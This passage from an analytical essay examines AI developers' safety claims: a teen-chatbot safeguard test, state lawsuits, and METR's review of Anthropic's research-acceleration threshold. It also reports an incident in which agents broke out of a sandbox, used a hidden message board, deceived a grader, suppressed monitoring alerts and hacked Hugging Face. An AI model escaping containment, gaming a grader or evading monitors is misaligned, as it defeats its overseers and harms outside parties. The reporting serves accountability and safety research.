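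That last measure is arguably the fairest, because the psychiatrists judged that each prompt needed some crisis resource, not necessarily a hotline. On that measure, ChatGPT for Teens and the earlier version both failed to give a resource about a quarter of the time. The evidence that ChatGPT misses many teenagers in crisis is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got worse. The institute requires 95 per cent for the most severe harms. OpenAI never promised to meet that figure, but a parent might reasonably expect something close to it.

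Fried reports that OpenAI told Axios its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18 over the period. This could be true even if the institute's figures are right. Suppose teenagers' real conversations were all about either drugs or suicide and self-harm. On the institute's figures, the overall share of answers with a hotline would have risen if more than 17 per cent of those conversations were about drugs. The number of hotlines shown could also have risen only because more teenagers asked for help. To tell whether the safeguard had improved, outsiders would need the number of conversations on each topic and the share of them that got a hotline.

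### The alerts that did not arrive

The institute tested alerts by creating more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the teenager explicitly disclosed the problem in each one. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI had said its employees review all flagged content before parents are notified, which it aims to do within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

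OpenAI objected that a newly linked account cannot send alerts for several hours and that the researchers "didn't wait long enough" (KJZZ, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). In a statement published in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company said that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended too early, "making their findings inaccurate". The delay is a serious objection to the test of alerts, but the company's broader claim goes too far, because the delay has no obvious bearing on whether ChatGPT names a hotline or talks like a friend.

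According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI, before testing, that the teen features had fully launched. This does not answer the objection, since a feature can be generally available but not yet active on a particular account. The institute's better reply is that it rechecked its accounts when OpenAI told it about the delay of roughly three hours, and found that some had been linked for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, said that "several" of these had still produced no alerts.

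Accounts that could not yet send alerts tell us nothing about whether alerts work. The result therefore depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the institute has not said. Suppose that $k$ of them had, and that the system catches a share $q$ of such conversations. The chance of seeing no alerts at all is

$$(1-q)^k$$

If "several" means four, a system that catches 90 per cent of these conversations would miss all four once in 10,000 such tests, and one that catches half would miss all four once in 16. Missing all four would rule out a catch rate above about 53 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If there were twelve such accounts and the system missed them all, the limit would be about 22 per cent.

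So failures on even a few properly linked accounts would show that the alerts are unreliable, provided the failures were independent. A single fault could have stopped the alerts on all of them, and OpenAI told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages. A brief fault would be a partial defence, but it would still have left any parent who got no alert uninformed.

OpenAI's objection is stronger against the institute's explanation of why the alerts failed. The institute received four alerts in its main test, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that alerts depend on an account's history more than on how serious a teenager's messages are. But those accounts had also been linked for much longer. After the launch, one of them produced two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders, each within an hour of testing on the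 topic. Before the launch, the two alerts had taken three hours and three days. The system can evidently work, and it may have become faster. To find out what triggers alerts, the institute could link new accounts, wait a day, and give half of them a few weeks of harmless conversation before the first disclosure.

OpenAI also left the three-hour delay out of its announcement. It updated a help page to mention the delay only after seeing the institute's findings. A parent who links the accounts because she is worried about her child tonight needs to know that no alert can arrive right away.

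Testers also tried out age prediction. They registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days talking like young teenagers and sometimes said outright that they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The company says that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get weaker extra protections in the meantime. If so, the test was too short to show that age prediction fails, but the announcement had not mentioned that it could take two weeks.

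Parents may also be reassured when they receive no alert, but how much reassurance is justified depends on how many crises the system catches. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that their child is in crisis and has told ChatGPT about it, and suppose the system never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90 per cent of such cases, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent when no alert arrives. If it catches only 10 per cent, the probability is still about 4.5 per cent, and the parent would be wrong to relax.

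### An evaluator that campaigns and takes industry money

Common Sense Media campaigns for children, so it is not a neutral tester, and an alarming report draws more attention than a mild one. It had already rated ChatGPT "high risk" in October 2025 and its mental-health support an "unacceptable risk" that November. If a group called almost every chatbot unacceptable, its verdict would hardly depend on the product, which is also the problem with a company that calls all its products safe. The institute's overall rating of ChatGPT for Teens as an "unacceptable risk" is therefore weaker evidence than its counts, which another group could check by running similar prompts.

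The institute also receives money from the industry it judges. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is one of its funders, and Common Sense Media itself takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses the industry funding and says the institute has complete control over what it publishes. Such funding usually tempts an evaluator to be lenient, so it would be a good reason to discount praise for ChatGPT but is a poor reason to doubt criticism of it.

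The institute showed OpenAI a draft and made some corrections. It published results that favoured the company, and the note about linking times, which weakens its own most striking finding. But it did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another. That matters little where they were looking for a hotline number, but more where they judged whether an answer was too friendly, because that judgement leaves as much room for disagreement as the borderline tumours in Dow's rats did.

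### When a misleading safety claim breaks the law

If OpenAI's promises gave parents a false impression, the company may have broken the law even if every sentence was true. Every American state prohibits deceptive business practices. The details vary, but many state courts use the FTC's standard as a guide. Since 1983, the FTC has treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A company can mislead by leaving out an important fact, and in many states the government does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Vague boasts are usually lawful because reasonable people do not rely on them.

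A company that says only "we tested it" may be responsible for an implied safety claim if its advertising as a whole leads reasonable customers to believe that the product is safe. The government can also challenge that claim without proving that it caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a lawsuit over a suicide.

By this standard, OpenAI would have a good defence of Study Hours, because it described them accurately. Its defence of the promised alerts is more doubtful. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable parent would expect alerts to start as soon as the accounts are linked, and whether the word "limited" was enough of a warning. The announcement also quotes a maths teacher who says the homework reminder can guide students and "not simply hand them an answer". The FTC generally holds advertisers responsible for what their endorsers say.

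### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, a week after the institute published its test, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, they allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot encouraged emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and gave instructions for self-harm and violence. The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also call ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers public health or safety.

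These suits do not settle whether ChatGPT for Teens is safe. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents they describe may predate its launch, although the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The eight suits are also not independent investigations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so an outsider who has read one complaint should not become much more confident after reading the other seven.

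OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or other productive purposes. Those figures may be accurate, but they don't refute the allegation, because a safeguard for teenagers in crisis has to work for the few who need it, and they may use ChatGPT very differently from the average teenager.

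Florida had sued first, on 1 June, alleging that OpenAI hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants a court, among other things, to stop the company from "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe". California sued on 16 November over OpenAI's security promises, and Oregon sued a day later for at least $2 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon's complaint does cover ChatGPT for Teens and cites the institute's finding that about a quarter of answers to crisis prompts offered no resource.

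No state has yet proved its case against OpenAI. The claims in the eight October suits were still allegations when the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) wrote about them on 4 December. In May 2026 an Iowa court let a similar case go ahead, the state's consumer-fraud suit against the games platform Roblox, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*. The ruling lets the state try to prove its allegations but does not establish that they are true.

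### What Meta said and what its researchers had found

Several of the claims against OpenAI resemble those that the states had just settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General File Lawsuits Against Meta*, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had knowingly designed features that addict children while falsely assuring the public that the features were safe.

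The case against Meta drew on the company's own research. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal slides, including one about Instagram from 2019 that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." That May, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues it asked about, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The surveys also measured only what teenagers believed, so they cannot establish what Instagram caused. Mosseri's statement could even be true, since a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. But a parent deciding whether to let a daughter with an eating disorder use Instagram would have wanted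 to know about that minority. Meta knew of evidence that some girls were suffering, yet it reassured the public with a statement about teenagers in general.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt stronger safety measures for children. Levy reports that the settlement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved the claims of nearly every state. It shows that states can make a company pay heavily over claims of this kind, though it is not a finding that Meta deceived anyone and does not bind any court that hears the cases against OpenAI. The sum is close to the $20 billion that Volkswagen's diesels cost the company in the United States. The settlement came almost five years after the slides became public, by which time many of the girls in the surveys were adults.

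The public evidence against OpenAI differs from the evidence against Meta because the institute tested the product from outside and could not see what OpenAI knew when it made its promises. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed warnings, which, if true, would make the case more like Meta's. OpenAI has known about the institute's results since it reviewed the draft, so it would be harder for the company to claim ignorance if it repeated the same promises without fixing the faults or showing that the tests were wrong.

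The lawsuits may also settle the dispute about alerts, because each side can demand relevant records from the other. OpenAI's records could show when each test account became able to send alerts, whether its software flagged the conversations, and what its reviewers decided.

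## OpenAI's assurances about isolated testing and the Hugging Face attack

Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT by posing as teenagers, but nobody outside OpenAI can watch the company test unreleased models. When a developer says that it runs dangerous experiments in isolation and under supervision, the public mostly has to take its word. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and OpenAI took another week to work out that the agents were its own.

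### The promise of isolation

OpenAI tests how well a model can hack by having it try to break into practice targets. It switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests, because it can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. The two main protections left are monitoring and the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside.

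The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, says that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and had listed robust monitoring and secure sandboxes among its safeguards. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, and an opponent's paraphrase can make a cautious statement sound like a guarantee. But OpenAI used similar language even after the attack. In its 21 July post disclosing its agents' escape, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment".

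These assurances amount to two claims: that the sandbox will contain the model being tested, and that somebody will notice if it does not. An honest company can easily be wrong about containment, because the sandbox may have an undiscovered flaw. It has less excuse for being wrong about monitoring, since it can check whether anyone is watching and whether warnings reach the people who need them.

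### Eight weeks of warning signs

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such a message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
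| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | Hacking tests have resumed, and agents have set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

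OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for the sandbox failure, because the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. The monitoring failure is harder to excuse. One team had seen the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They closed the route they knew of and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and then the tests resumed. As with the ten-second simulator test at Boeing, a warning known inside the company had not reached the people making the decision.

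Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. When OpenAI later searched its records of the agents' written reasoning, it found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. By then, however, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring software, and the version it had in May might have missed some of this.

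Accounts differ on who discovered the problem. OpenAI said in its first post that its own security team had found the unusual activity, while California says that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconciles the two accounts, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After investigating its own alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's alert came only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems, and the agents had spent those days breaking further into OpenAI's.

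Once OpenAI knew, it went public within a day. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company did not understand what one of its teams had seen. A law requiring developers to report an attack within three days would have changed little if the three days had started on 20 July, but might have given Hugging Face more than six weeks' warning if they had started in late May. OpenAI was still finding other victims after it went public. On 28 July it said that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

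### Six days on site

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and methods. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they stayed six days in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

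About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking exercises, many of which turned out to be impossible. The 898 exercises included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board.

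The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises. But they had read that the marking program would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, corrected this part of the company's first account, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the marking program worked. This matters for preventing a repeat because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the main motive.

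The extra visits made the report much better. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a set of 1,196, covering almost every agent that had used the main board during the attack. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, and estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data for this check.

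Three people could not read all this in six days, since a single transcript could be several million words or word fragments long. They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They found that it had overlooked a large part of the data for a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect that other errors remain.

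GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. According to the investigators, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. This matters more for judgements about motive than for the number of messages, which is easy to check. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) is that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the marking program. A sympathetic reader of the transcripts would be likely to reach this finding, which is one of the more reassuring ones.

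### What the investigators were not asked

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. It excluded how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators' report therefore could not establish whether OpenAI's testing had been isolated and monitored as the company claimed. Most of what the public knows about the isolation and monitoring comes from OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

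OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing without explanation, and they wrote that nothing was. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also disclosed a concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions on wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

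Readers argued about these terms when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* appeared on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators next time. Another replied that the company had at least let them come back for more data. The first is right that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. But the report is hardly flattering to the company, so the power to redact evidently did not suppress the main facts. OpenAI's control over the questions mattered more, because it kept the investigators away from the claim most in need of checking. (In November OpenAI agreed to admit four outside assessors, including METR.)

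A better way to test the monitoring would be for an outside evaluator to arrange for an agent to break a rule inside the sandbox, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they took to notice. A few such drills would be enough to expose a bad system, but not to show that a system works well. If the company noticed ten out of ten, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident only that it would notice at least 74 per cent of such events. Showing with the same confidence that it would notice at least 95 per cent would take 59 drills without a miss. The drills would also have to resemble real misbehaviour, or the company could pass them and still miss real violations, as Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test but exceeded emissions limits on the road.

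### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state says that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes misled customers and the public. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models after seeing evidence that it could not contain them. The state therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" rather than a story about machines running amok. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties.

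According to Broadband Breakfast, the complaint also relies on OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If so, even a company that monitors its agents closely could be mistaken about how much it sees.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the state has reported the number fairly, it is probably not too high, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. So many incidents make it much harder to describe the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

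But the count of 80 incidents is weak evidence of how dangerous they were. "Lost control" is the state's phrase, and it could cover anything from one agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack by hundreds. It is also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran. Its July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents, so 80 incidents might be a tiny share of all runs. A company that monitors well will also find more incidents, so a rival that reported fewer would not necessarily be safer. OpenAI may have found some of the 80 only because it searched its old records after July.

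OpenAI could answer many of these questions with a list of the incidents that gave the date of each, what the agent reached, how long the company took to notice and whether anyone outside was harmed. California says that OpenAI has refused to provide such details. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office served a subpoena in September and is still waiting for answers to its detailed questions.

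OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before the attack. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had broken its own published safety commitments when it launched a coding model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). That was also only an allegation, and it concerned a product release rather than a sandbox.

A court will have to decide what OpenAI promised in its assurances about isolated testing. A reasonable reader would not take "isolated" to mean that agents could not possibly escape, so their escape alone does not make the word misleading. The state's argument about oversight is stronger, because OpenAI's own account shows that agents misbehaved for weeks without the right people knowing. No court had tested any of the allegations when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*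 appeared in mid-November.

### OpenAI's reply, and what candour cost it

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that after the incident the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. He said it had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general, he said, but the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had found.

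The last point is well supported. Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents are a good reason not to treat OpenAI as uniquely careless, and California would have to explain why it sued only one company. But they do not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people. If no developer can reliably contain its most capable agents, any developer that promises secure testing should disclose that it can't guarantee containment.

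OpenAI's openness is also evidence in its favour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI would have found it hard to hide its role for long. But outsiders could hardly have discovered that an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, or that misbehaviour had increased during training. OpenAI published both facts, though they damaged its defence. Such admissions deserve more belief than its assurances, and they make its whole account of the incident more credible, even if it left these details out of its first post.

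Some of OpenAI's safety measures also held back its work. It barred even its own researchers from using the model mainly responsible, delayed training its most advanced models, and accepted tighter controls that slowed its research. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The decision makes it more believable that OpenAI now acts on bad test results, since a company that cared only about appearances might have released the model. But California was already investigating by then, so another escape would have been especially damaging. The decision also isn't evidence that the company was watching its agents properly in June.

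California drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures to build its case, and other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. The state has tried to discourage silence by treating the missing details of the 80 incidents as a further reason to sue. Whether that works will depend on whether the court makes OpenAI hand over the records. If it does not, a developer that investigates its failures and publishes them could end up worse off than one that never investigates.

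## METR's check of Anthropic's claim about automated research

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR eleven weeks and let it examine a safety claim directly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement kept them from judging its safeguards. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR concluded that the doubling had plausibly happened already, but agreed that the danger was still low. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

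### A threshold for early warning

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the dangers of its models. One chapter of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers automated research, the use of AI to develop better AI. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from this research "low", but with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

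Anthropic also said that its models had not crossed its early-warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the company's definition of that threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this would mean making two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.) Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If it wrongly believes that it has not reached the threshold, those precautions will come late.

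A doubling matters because better models can speed up research, which produces still better models, and each round leaves less time for testing. Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and needs three months to test each one. If it doubled its pace, the next model would be ready just as it finished testing the last.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the same chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic called the risk "very low". METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate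 greatly well before AI could do all of it by itself.

In August Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes. The new threshold may well be better than the old one, but a company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it could adjust either the threshold or the judgement. This makes an outside check more valuable.

### What METR could see

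The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code changes and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 important staff on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, which left out the most sensitive ones. Two researchers who knew the subject especially well met METR often and spent a lot of time collecting data for it. Anthropic refused a few requests.

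METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic for the test scores, much as outsiders rely on Waymo for its mileage.

Even so, METR had information about unreleased models that the public lacked. Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October without releasing them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including these models made a lasting acceleration more plausible, whereas someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Anthropic's products.

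### How much faster, and how much of it is AI

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but some disagreed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

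The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests, which Anthropic adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2.

The real uncertainty is wider than this interval, which, as Brinsa explains, allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, its estimate was only 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Another is that other developers tune their models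 to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's computing power for training. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

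In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long. For example, researchers still have to wait for a training run to finish, however quickly they wrote the code for it. Staff had voted with emoji, and METR sensibly treated the polls as very loose evidence.

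These figures may put Anthropic over its threshold, depending on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part AI causes. The company's definition refers to the rate of progress before AI helped, so it could include a speed-up from any cause. But its public claim was about AI's contribution. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The table shows the difference this makes if AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration.

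| METR's estimate for October 2026 | Pace from all causes | Pace counting only AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of its judgement | 1.3 | 1.24 |
| Test scores | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Overall judgement | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| High end of its judgement | 3.0 | 2.6 |

These figures compare October with a period when AI was already helping with research. If AI had made research 5 or 6 per cent faster in that earlier period, the factor of 1.9 from the test scores would amount to a doubling of the rate before AI. If only AI's share is counted, a doubling would require an earlier speed-up of about 16 per cent. Both speed-ups are plausible, so a company could argue in good faith that it was above or below its own threshold.

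METR found no significant obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this finding because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### "Not yet" in public, "plausible" in private

METR examined the August claim itself in a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

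These two conclusions are consistent, because crossing an early-warning threshold is a reason to tighten precautions but does not mean that disaster is close. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was doing little of it on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

METR had also read a private version of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

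So Anthropic left out how close it thought it was to the threshold, but it did not hide a belief that it had crossed it. A driver whose unreliable speedometer reads 69 can honestly tell passengers that he thinks he is under the limit of 70, but they would want to know about the speedometer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

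This matters when deciding how soon precautions are needed. Suppose Anthropic was 60 per cent sure in July that it had not crossed the threshold. By the rule for the standard of proof, waiting would have been reasonable only if the harm from late precautions was less than 1.5 times the benefit of waiting. A reader who took "not yet" to mean 95 per cent sure would have accepted waiting even if the harm was up to 19 times the benefit.

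In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. That does not contradict either the August report or METR's later estimate of about 2. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and "at least 1.5" in September would probably have guessed that the true figure was around 1.6 or 1.7.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, went further than her colleagues' report. She said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She was describing the situation in November, so her view does not show that Anthropic was wrong in July. It also isn't a second independent finding, because she relied on the same assessment.

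Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He left the threshold question to a report that Anthropic planned to publish "in the coming weeks". His admission that the number is hard to know is believable, but it weakens the August claim, which depended on the number being below 2.

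Outside checks can also fall behind a technology that changes this fast. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date to which it applied. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months. It also finished training two more models, which METR's agreement that the risk was low did not cover. METR learned a good deal about October from the same work, but a reader who remembers only that outsiders agreed the risk was "low" may apply the word to models that nobody outside the company had assessed for danger.

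### What the redactions took away

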